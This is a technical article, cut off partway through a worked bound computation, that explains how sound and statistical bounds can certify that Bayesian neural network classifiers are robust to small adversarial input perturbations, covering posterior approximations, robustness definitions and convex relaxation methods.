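# Proving that a Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples: sound bounds on the posterior predictive by convex relaxation

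## Adversarial examples and Bayesian neural networks

The weights of a Bayesian neural network (BNN) follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Its prediction is the average of the predictions of all the networks in that distribution, weighted by their probability. Like ordinary networks, BNNs can have adversarial examples, which are inputs very close to a given input on which the decision is wrong or changed. Since about 2020, researchers have developed methods to prove that a particular BNN has no adversarial examples in a given neighbourhood of an input. These methods combine two older subjects, the verification of ordinary networks and approximate Bayesian inference.

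### Networks and adversarial examples

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to every entry. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones by zero. Starting from the input h₀ = x, layer k computes

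hₖ = ReLU(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

The last layer leaves out the ReLU. For a classifier its output f(x) holds one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(c | x, w) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

Here w stands for all the weights and biases. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so a single network predicts the class with the largest logit.

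Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and image they tested, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. On AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the change averaged about 0.0065 per pixel. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples therefore seem to occupy small regions that random sampling around an image would almost never hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that networks often give these wrong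 answers with high confidence, so confidence is not a reliable way to detect them.

"Close" needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is the maximum norm, the largest change in any single coordinate, and the set of inputs within distance ε of x₀ is the ε-ball

T = { x : |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

In this norm the ball is a box. For images, ε is usually a small multiple of 1/255, one step of colour intensity, so ε = 2/255 lets every pixel change by up to two steps at once. Wicker (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, concedes that such a ball does not capture all the inputs a person would regard as the same. But an adversarial example inside it is still a failure worth knowing about, and the box shape makes the mathematics much easier.

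### Failed attacks and sound bounds

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at the original input and computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the ball, and repeats. If the search ends on a misclassified input, that input is an adversarial example, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on it.

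Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. The loss has many local peaks, and PGD can circle below one of them while a higher one lies elsewhere in the ball. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The median image took three steps, but some took thousands. An attack stopped after a hundred steps would have counted those images as robust. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the share that are robust. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score on the standard benchmark may reflect a strong defence or just a weak attack.

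A network can resist standard attacks and still have adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, which better attacks could overcome. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) deliberately built such cases by training 26 networks to misclassify chosen points and behave well under attack everywhere else. This produced 206 known adversarial examples that standard attacks do not find.

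Checking every input individually is infeasible. A digit image has 784 pixels, and if each may go one step up, go one step down or stay the same, the ball holds up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. A proof has to use bounds that cover all of them at once. If a calculation shows that the logit of the correct class is at least 2.1 everywhere in T, and that every other logit is at most 1.4, then the correct class has the highest logit on every input in T.

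A bound is sound if it is never wrong, though it may be too loose to be useful. If the same calculation had returned 0.3 and 1.4, both numbers could be correct without settling whether the property holds. A sound bound tight enough to prove the property is called a certificate.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define soundness and completeness for a verifier, a program that may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Under this definition, an attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, even though it can miss adversarial examples that exist. From here on, a complete method therefore means a sound one that, given enough time, settles every case. Complete methods exist for ordinary ReLU networks, but the problem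 is NP-hard and their running time can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. Sound but incomplete methods are faster, but they sometimes answer "unknown".

The scoring of the annual competition for such programs shows that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

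### Weights with a probability distribution

Ordinary training picks one weight vector that fits the data. Many others would fit about as well, and they may disagree on new inputs. Bayesian learning keeps them all, in proportion to their plausibility. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights before any data; a wide Gaussian is a common choice. The likelihood p(D|w) measures how well the weights w explain the training data D. For independent examples it is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the observed labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

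p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w).

For a new input x, the prediction is the posterior predictive, the average of the networks' outputs over the posterior:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compare this to an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

The posterior predictive is a distribution, but a user usually wants one answer, and the best answer depends on the loss function. Under 0-1 loss, every error has a loss of 1, so choosing class c has an expected loss of 1 − p(c|x,D), and the best choice is the class with the largest posterior predictive probability. Under squared loss, which is usual for regression, the best choice is the mean of the posterior predictive. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) use these two rules to define a BNN's decision in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*.

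In a single network, the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, so a proof about the network's decision can ignore the softmax. A BNN averages probabilities over many networks, and the class with the highest average logit may not have the highest average probability. Take three equally likely networks and two classes, A and B. In one network, A's logit is 10 higher than B's, and in the other two it is 2 lower. A's logit is 2 higher on average, but its probabilities are about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which average to 0.41, so the BNN chooses B. A proof about a BNN's decision therefore has to carry its bounds through the softmax before averaging.

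### Four ways to approximate the posterior

Neither the posterior nor the predictive integral has a usable closed form for neural networks, so in practice every BNN uses an approximation, of which four kinds are common.

Variational inference (VI) replaces the posterior by a simple distribution q(w), usually a Gaussian in which every weight is independent and has its own mean and variance. Training adjusts these means and variances to bring q as close as possible to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Blundell and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising

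KL[ q(w) ‖ p(w) ] − E_q[ log p(D|w) ],

where the first term penalises distance from the prior and the second rewards fit to the data. The price is modest, two numbers per weight in place of one, and ordinary gradient training works with small changes. The weakness is the shape. The true posterior has many separate peaks, and the usual Gaussian covers one.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior and returns a finite set of sampled weight vectors. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps using gradients over the whole data set, and then accepts or rejects its final position. HMC yields samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough, but running it that long is difficult. Izmailov,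 Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier with 512 specialised processors, and they note that one sample can require tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting by switching off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Under the Bayesian interpretation, units are also switched off at random during prediction, and the outputs of many random passes are averaged. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to one weight vector with some entries set to zero, so the approximate posterior is a distribution over copies of a single trained network with different units removed. Dropout adds almost no computation to training. However, the designer normally fixes the dropout probabilities beforehand, so the distribution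 only crudely represents the uncertainty that remains given the data.

An ensemble is an even cruder method. It trains the same architecture several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. Each member lies near one peak of the posterior, and the spread around each peak is lost. Still, Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of such ensembles were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard VI were. Apparently, covering several peaks matters more for the averaged prediction than capturing the spread around one.

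For proving a bound, the important difference is whether the approximate posterior is finite or continuous. HMC and ensembles give a short list of weight vectors, so the predictive integral becomes a finite sum. Dropout also gives a finite list, but usually one far too long to write out. Gaussian VI gives a continuous distribution in which every weight can take any value, however improbable. In all four cases the proof concerns the distribution that produces the predictions, so Wicker and colleagues write p(w|D) for the approximation as well, a convention also used below.

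### The minimum of an average

Let c be the required class and T the input region. The quantity to bound is

min over x in T of E[ p(c|x,w) ], with w drawn from p(w|D).

If a sound lower bound on this minimum exceeds one half, c wins everywhere in T, however many classes there are. With more than two classes it is also enough that the lower bound for c exceeds a sound upper bound for each rival. (Another property, the posterior probability of drawing a network that is itself robust, calls for different bounds.)

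The problem combines a minimum over inputs with an average over weights, and each is manageable alone. If the weights are fixed, the task is to minimize one known function over a box. The function is not convex, so finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but good solvers and relaxations exist. Averaging the output at a fixed input involves perhaps millions of weights, which rules out exact integration. Sampling still works well, because the typical error of an average over randomly drawn networks shrinks as the inverse square root of their number.

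Put together, the two halves spoil each other's methods. Sampling estimates the average at one input, while the adversary may choose any input in T, including one where the estimate happens to be too high. Even with statistical guarantees the conclusion holds only with some chosen probability below 1. Verifiers for ordinary networks, for their part, assume fixed weights, and a Gaussian posterior offers infinitely many networks to verify. Verifying them one at a time would not answer the question anyway. The adversary has to pick a single x that faces the whole average, and the input that is worst for one network may be harmless to the next. In symbols,

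min over x of E[ p(c|x,w) ] ≥ E[ min over x of p(c|x,w) ].

The right-hand side is a valid lower bound, but it lets the adversary choose a different input for each network, so it can be much too pessimistic. Because exact computation is infeasible, *BNN-DP* (2023) aims to compute upper and lower bounds.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A running example helps to compare such bounds. Take one input, one hidden unit, two weights and no biases:

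f(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x).

With two classes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid, so the probability of class 1 is sigmoid(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)). Under the posterior, the weights are independent Gaussians, w1 ~ N(1, 0.1²) and w2 ~ N(2, 0.2²). The input region is T = [0.9, 1.1], the ball of radius ε = 0.1 around x₀ = 1.

The ReLU hardly matters here, because w1 would have to fall ten standard deviations below its mean to be negative. Without the ReLU, the logit is w1·w2·x, which has mean 2x and variance 0.0804x². The sigmoid is concave in this range, so averaging over the weights gives a probability slightly below the one at the mean weights.

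| Input x | Mean logit | Standard deviation of logit | Probability at mean weights | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.26 | 0.858 | 0.855 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.31 | 0.900 | 0.897 |

The averaged probability rises with x, from about 0.86 at the left end to about 0.90 at the right, so its minimum over T is 0.855 and the BNN chooses class 1 throughout. A lower bound of 0.80 would be enough to prove that the BNN always chooses class 1. A bound of 0.45 would be sound but too low to prove this. A bound of 0.87 would be wrong because it exceeds the minimum, even though the decision it supports is correct.

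## Two meanings of robustness for a Bayesian network

A BNN can be called robust on the region T if its averaged decision is the required one on every input in T, or if a large share of the networks in its posterior are each robust on T. Researchers study both properties, sometimes under similar names, but in general neither implies the other.

### The definitions

Both definitions start from a set S of acceptable outputs. Wicker and colleagues describe it by linear inequalities,

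S = { y : C y + d ≥ 0 },

where each row of the matrix C, with its entry in the vector d, states one condition. Suppose there are three classes and the first is the required one. Then the rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), with d = 0, demand y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₁ ≥ y₃. In regression, S is usually an interval around the target value.

Write fʷ for the single network with weights w. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network whose outputs are acceptable on all of T:

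P_safe(T, S) = Prob( fʷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T ), with w drawn from p(w|D).

Decision robustness concerns the BNN's decision ŷ(x), which already includes the average over the weights:

ŷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T.

A BNN either has decision robustness or lacks it, while P_safe is a number between 0 and 1, so someone must choose a threshold for it. A classifier's decision is a label, so in practice checking decision robustness means checking whether the vector of averaged class probabilities lies in S.

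The required class can be the true class or the class that the BNN predicts at the original input x₀. *BNN-DP* compares against the prediction at x₀. It defines a BNN as robust if ŷ(x) stays within a distance γ of ŷ(x₀) for all x in T, so a BNN that makes the same mistake everywhere in T still counts as robust.

The probabilistic notion came first. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) defined robustness as the probability that a model's prediction stays within δ of its value at the test point for every input in a set. Their models were mainly Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) then gave the definition of P_safe above in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada,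 Dathathri and colleagues (2021) objected that BNNs in practice predict by averaging, so it is enough for the averaged prediction to meet the requirement. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) also used a decision-based notion, based on whether the optimal decision stays the same near a test point.

### From class probabilities to a decision

Methods for classifiers typically return lower and upper bounds on the averaged probability of each class that hold throughout T. As before, the required class has the highest averaged probability throughout T if its lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound. Because the probabilities sum to one, the lower bounds on some classes can also tighten the upper bounds on others. For example, if class A has probability at least 0.45 and class C at least 0.20, class B has at most 0.35.

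Separate bounds can fail even when they are as tight as possible, because A may be lowest at one input and B highest at another. For simplicity, let T contain only two inputs:

| Input | A | B | C | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| x₂ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A wins at both. But the best separate bounds are A ≥ 0.40 and B ≤ 0.45, and they leave the decision open. The difference A − B is at least 0.05, which settles it. In general,

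min over x of E[ p(A|x,w) − p(B|x,w) ] ≥ min over x of E[ p(A|x,w) ] − max over x of E[ p(B|x,w) ],

so a tight bound on the difference always proves at least as much. Berrada and colleagues state their requirement in this form, with one condition for each rival class. With only two classes nothing is gained, since the difference is then just 2p(A|x,w) − 1.

The same technique helps with single networks. Suppose a hidden neuron has a value z between 1 and 2, and the logits of A and B are 3z and 2z. Taken separately, the logits range over [3, 6] and [2, 4], which overlap. But the difference between the logits is z, which is at least 1. Wicker and colleagues (2020) use this by combining the last layer's weights into the required differences before propagating the bounds through that layer.

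### How the two notions come apart

Consider three equally likely networks and a required class A. Each network gives A a probability of 1 on most of T and 0 on a small part of its own, and the three parts do not overlap. (Softmax never gives exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as one likes.)

| Part of T | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where network 1 fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
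| Where network 2 fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Where network 3 fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No individual network is robust on T, so P_safe is 0. But the average of the networks' predictions gives class A a probability of at least 2/3 everywhere in T, so the BNN has no adversarial example there.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and throughout T, 60% of the networks give A a probability of 0.51 while the other 40% give it 0.01. Then P_safe is 0.6, because 60% of the networks predict A on all of T. But the networks that predict B are much more confident, so the averaged probability of A is only 0.6 · 0.51 + 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.31, and the BNN predicts B.

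Even a P_safe of 0.99 does not guarantee that the network's averaged prediction is class A. If 99% of the sampled networks give A a probability of 0.501 and the others give it almost zero, the average is 0.496. Only P_safe = 1 is enough by itself, because a class with the highest probability in every network also has the highest average probability. P_safe is normally below 1 for a Gaussian posterior, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every region of weight space, including regions where the network is wrong.

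There is a useful link once the definition of S includes a margin. Let H be the set of weights whose networks give A at least p on all of T, and let η be its posterior probability. For every x in T,

E[ p(A|x,w) ] ≥ ∫_H p(A|x,w) p(w|D) dw ≥ η · p.

The first step drops the networks outside H, whose contribution cannot be negative. The second holds because the networks in H give A a probability of at least p at every input in T, so the same η applies to all of T. With two classes, this proves the decision whenever ηp exceeds one half. If η is 0.9, p must be above 0.56, and if η is 0.6, p must be above 0.83. If η is one half or less, no value of p is large enough.

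Wicker and colleagues proved a version of this inequality in 2020 using Markov's inequality, but they state it for the network's outputs in general. Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative quantity, such as a probability, and logits and regression outputs can be negative. If half the networks output 2 and the other half −10, then P_safe for "output above 1" is 0.5, but the average is −4. So the inequality should be applied to the softmax probabilities.

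The small network introduced earlier, with two Gaussian weights and T = [0.9, 1.1], illustrates the link. Almost all networks drawn from it choose class 1 on the whole of T, and about 95% of them give class 1 a probability of at least 0.80 throughout T. The averaged probability is therefore at least 0.95 · 0.80 = 0.76. This bound is below the true minimum of 0.855, but it is easily high enough to prove that the averaged prediction is class 1 throughout T.

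For the three networks that fail in different places, however, the link gives only the trivial lower bound of 0, although the true minimum is 2/3. This is because each network gives A a probability of 0 somewhere in T.

### When the adversary chooses

The two notions differ in when the adversary picks the input. Against the averaged decision, the adversary must pick one input for all the networks at once. With the three networks in the table, every choice leaves A with at least 2/3. P_safe corresponds to a stronger adversary, who sees which network the system has drawn before picking the input. In this example, that adversary always wins by picking an input from the part of T where the drawn network fails.

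Some systems do draw a new network at random for each query, and the adversary may have to pick the input before the draw. In the example the attack then succeeds one time in three. The relevant quantity is

min over x of Prob( fʷ(x) ∈ S ),

the lowest share of networks that are right at any one input. It equals 2/3 here, and it can never be lower than P_safe. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), drawing a member at random can never make an ensemble less robust than its least robust member, but a deterministic ensemble has no such guarantee. "Robust" there refers to an error rate over many images. Suppose three classifiers are each confidently wrong on a different third of the images and barely right on the rest. Each has an error rate of one third, but their average is wrong on every image.

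Real classifiers also differ in where they fail. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) reports that noise that fools one model may have no effect on another. Sometimes no single noise pattern fools all the models, so its attacks have to choose at random among several.

For a verifier, this timing corresponds to whether it takes the minimum over inputs before or after averaging over networks. Averaging each network's own minimum still gives a sound bound, but in the three-network example that bound is 0. Methods that work with boxes of weights can lose precision in the same way, because they take the worst input separately for each box.

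Splitting T fixes the example. On the part where network 1 fails, the three minima are 0, 1 and 1, so their average is 2/3. The average is at least 2/3 on the other parts too, so together these bounds prove the decision for all of T. Splitting takes little computation with one input coordinate, but with 784 pixels, even cutting each coordinate's range in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

The loss from using the wrong order depends on how far the networks disagree about the worst input. In the two-weight example, almost every network gives class 1 its lowest probability at x = 0.9, so the order hardly matters. The loss can be total when neighbouring inputs are bad for different networks.

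### Certificates of uncertainty

Bounds on the averaged probabilities can also prove that a BNN's confidence stays low on inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a photograph of a shoe shown to a digit classifier. A user might reject every answer with a confidence below some threshold τ, and an adversary could try to alter the photograph until the classifier labels it a 7 with confidence of at least τ. If the upper bound on every class's probability is below τ on all of T, no change within T can do this. Here S is the set of probability vectors with no entry above τ.

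The threshold must exceed 1 divided by the number of classes, because the leading class always has at least that probability. With ten classes, it must be above 0.1.

Wicker and colleagues tested such certificates on a BNN trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They showed it 1,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and set τ to 0.4. Without perturbation, the BNN's confidence was about 0.25 or less. The upper bounds, averaged over the images, supported a certificate up to ε = 0.06 but gave no guarantee at ε = 0.10.

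Their other test used a BNN that distinguishes two German traffic signs, with ε = 2/255 and τ = 0.55. They certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. With two classes, a confidence below 0.55 means that both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55. These figures need some caution, because a network that always output 0.5 would pass all of these tests, and this BNN classified only 72% of the test images correctly. Certificates of uncertainty are informative only alongside evidence that the BNN is more confident on genuine inputs. For the real signs, they certified a correct decision on 53.8% of 250 test images, but that requires only a probability above one half, so a sign certified as correct could also be certified as uncertain.

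Berrada and colleagues avoid fixing a threshold by using the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence separates familiar inputs from foreign ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen foreign one, so guessing gives 50%. To obtain a guaranteed AUC, they replace the confidence on each foreign image with its upper bound over T. For a small BNN trained on MNIST, with foreign characters from the related collection EMNIST and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed AUC was 65.0% and the AUC under the attack they tried was 86.9%. The true worst case lies between these figures, so the BNN provably does better than guessing at this ε. At ε = 0.05 the guaranteed AUC fell to 36.1%, which is too low to prove that the BNN does better than guessing.

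### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A statistical bound comes from a random sample and, unlike a sound bound, holds only with probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. It is usually much easier to obtain.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the share of networks that are not robust. Their procedure draws a weight vector from the posterior, which gives an ordinary network, and passes this network to an existing verifier. The verifier decides whether any input in T violates the requirement. After n draws, the estimate p̂ is the fraction of networks with a violation. The user sets an error θ and a failure probability γ in advance, and the procedure has to satisfy

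Prob( |p̂ − p| > θ ) ≤ γ,

where p is the true share. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value, gives a sufficient sample size of

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

The experiments used θ = γ = 0.075, which requires 292 networks. Each draw means solving a verification problem, so Cardelli and colleagues try to stop earlier. After every draw, they compute a confidence interval for p and apply Massart's sharper bound, which needs fewer samples when p is near 0 or 1. They need at most 171 networks if the whole interval lies below 0.1, and at most 181 if it lies above 0.9.

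With these settings, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth in at least 92.5% of runs. Increasing the confidence by lowering γ to one in a million, with θ still at 0.075, raises the Chernoff sample to only 1,290 networks. Reducing θ takes many more networks, because the sample size grows with the inverse square of θ. An error of 0.01 at that same γ takes about 72,500 networks, each of which needs verifying.

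Only the weights are sampled at random. For each sampled network the verifier considers every input in T, so the result is still a worst-case statement about inputs. It concerns the share of non-robust networks and does not directly bound the averaged decision, but the ηp link can convert it into such a bound. If the procedure found that 95% of networks give A a probability of at least 0.9 on all of T, with an error of at most 0.075, the averaged probability would be at least 0.875 · 0.9 ≈ 0.79, with the same confidence of 92.5%.

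The verifier available at the time was too slow for whole images, so the verified experiments varied only a small marked feature of each digit, on a network that distinguished ones from sevens. The full-image experiments used standard gradient attacks instead, run separately on each sampled network. Those results only estimate how often known attacks succeed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample the inputs as well as the weights. Their tool, RAC-BNN, draws inputs from a chosen distribution of perturbations and weights from the posterior, then encloses the resulting outputs in a polytope, a region with flat faces. The user fixes the directions of the faces, and the tool moves each face inward until it touches the outermost sample. In one MNIST experiment with 16 faces, 665 samples were enough to ensure, with 95% confidence,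 that at most 5% of the output probability lies outside the polytope.

The tool also estimates how bad the worst cases are. It scores each output by the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class, so −1 means the network is confidently right and +1 means it is confidently wrong. It then computes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average score over the worst fraction α of cases, or the ordinary average when α = 1. On MNIST, estimating the ordinary average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 2,520 samples, and estimating the average over the worst quarter takes 38,844. Halving α or the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. The largest number reported is 1,706,025, for a regression task on a robot arm. The theory assumes independent outputs, so each should come from a newly sampled input and a newly sampled network.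 Pairing every sampled input with every sampled network, as the paper's notation suggests, would break that assumption.

The tail can look very different from the average. For a BNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, Zhang and colleagues report an average score of −0.191, where a negative score means a correct prediction. The average was 0.443 over the worst half of cases and 0.885 over the worst quarter, each to within 0.1. A randomly drawn network is therefore confidently wrong on a randomly perturbed image in a sizeable minority of cases.

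The paper also presents RAC-BNN as tighter and faster than *BNN-DP*. On MNIST, RAC-BNN's upper and lower bounds were 0.1 apart after 4 seconds, while *BNN-DP*'s were 1.572 apart after 25 seconds. But the two tools bound different quantities. *BNN-DP* bounds the averaged prediction at every input in T, including the worst one, while RAC-BNN bounds an average over random inputs. If a BNN were wrong on one millionth of T, 2,520 random inputs would miss that part more than 99% of the time, and even a hit would hardly change the average score. RAC-BNN's result could therefore be correct even if an adversarial example exists. The 2024 abstract calls the tool's approximation of the output set "sound", which Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed to "probabilistically sound" in the abstract of the later conference version.

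## Convex relaxation when the weights are fixed

A single network drawn from the posterior has fixed weights, and verifying it is an older problem than verifying a BNN. To prove that the network chooses class c on all of T, a verifier needs a positive lower bound on

min over x in T of f_c(x) − f_j(x)

for every rival class j. The methods for BNNs mostly adapt techniques that researchers first developed for this simpler problem.

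### Why the exact problem is hard

A ReLU neuron is on if its input z is positive and off otherwise. If every neuron's state is known, the network is a linear function of x, and a linear program can find its minimum over the inputs that produce those states. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. Suppose z lies between l and u on T. The neuron is always on if l ≥ 0 and always off if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that the limits allow both states. Unstable neurons can produce too many combinations of states to solve a linear program for each one. With 300 unstable neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although many of them may never occur.

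*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether some allowed input leads to a given kind of output, such as a wrong class, is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the same for networks that use only ReLU neurons and supplies a step missing from an earlier proof that the problem is NP-complete. Early exact solvers were also slow in practice. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), one such solver, Reluplex, could take several hours on a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons.

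Convex relaxation avoids the search over combinations by enclosing the values that the network can take in a larger, convex set, over which minimising is easy. Enlarging a set cannot raise its minimum, so the result is a sound lower bound. However, the minimum may lie at a point that no input produces, and then the bound is lower than the network's true minimum.

### Intervals

The simplest enclosing set is a box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from T, which is already a box, and computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint and radius. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and radii r, its linear part produces

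midpoints Wμ + b and radii |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two limits gives the new limits. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary predictions.

The intervals can widen quickly. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a small example with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no biases. The input x₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 3]. The first layer computes 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂. The second layer computes 4p − 2q and 2p + q, where p and q are the first layer's outputs. The final output is −2r + s, where r and s are the second layer's outputs.

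| Stage | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 before ReLU | [−5, 7] | [−10, 18] |
| Layer 1 after ReLU | [0, 7] | [0, 18] |
| Layer 2 before ReLU | [−36, 28] | [0, 32] |
| Layer 2 after ReLU | [0, 28] | [0, 32] |

IBP therefore puts the final output in [−56, 32], while its true range is about [−33, 18.9]. For the output to reach −56, the second layer would have to produce 28 and 0 at the same time. But 4p − 2q reaches 28 only if p = 7 and q = 0, and then 2p + q is 14. IBP misses this dependence because it keeps a separate interval for each neuron.

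### Triangles and linear programs

A tighter relaxation keeps the link between a neuron's input z and its output h = ReLU(z). For an unstable neuron, the graph of h against z is flat from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

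The last constraint is the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the graph. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used these constraints to approximate a whole network linearly. Stable neurons need no relaxation and the other layers are already linear, so minimising f_c − f_j over this approximation is a linear program.

Tighter limits l and u make the triangle smaller. Ehlers obtains the first limits from interval arithmetic. Solving two linear programs per neuron, one to minimise its value and one to maximise it, then tightens these limits, and a verifier can repeat this with the new triangles. This takes a lot of computation for large networks, which can have millions of neurons.

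*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) shows how to compute a bound without running a solver. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose feasible points each give a lower bound on the minimum of the first. The best feasible point gives the minimum itself, but any feasible point gives a sound bound, so the method can use a good guess instead of solving the dual.

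For the triangle program, Wong and Kolter show that the dual has the form of a backward pass through the network, like the one that computes gradients in training. The pass starts with the coefficients of the logits in f_c − f_j and multiplies them by the transposed weights of each layer. The coefficient becomes zero at a neuron that is always off and stays the same at one that is always on. At an unstable neuron, it is multiplied by either the chord's slope u/(u − l) or a number α between 0 and 1, depending on the coefficient's sign. Every α in this range is feasible, and Wong and Kolter set it to the chord's slope. They trained a network to improve this bound and obtained a digit classifier with a proven test error below 5.8% when every pixel may change by up to 0.1.

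### Linear bound propagation

The same kind of bound follows from substitution, without any mention of duality. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, call their version CROWN; DeepPoly, another well-known method, also works this way. Each unstable neuron gets one straight line below its graph and one above:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

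The upper line is the chord. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the ReLU.

To find a lower bound on the output, the method works backwards from the last layer. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. If a neuron's weight is positive, the method replaces the neuron by its lower line, and if the weight is negative, by its upper line. This leaves a linear function of the values before the ReLU, which are themselves linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting these and collecting terms gives a new weighted sum, one layer further back. After the first layer, what remains is a linear function a·x + d of the input, and its minimum over the ε-ball is

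a·x₀ − ε Σᵢ |aᵢ| + d.

In the example network, let s = 4p − 2q and t = 2p + q be the second layer's values before the ReLU. The output is −2 ReLU(s) + ReLU(t). Since t is never negative, ReLU(t) = t. The weight on ReLU(s) is negative, so its chord applies, with l = −36 and u = 28:

output ≥ −2 · (28/64)(s + 36) + t = −0.875s + t − 31.5.

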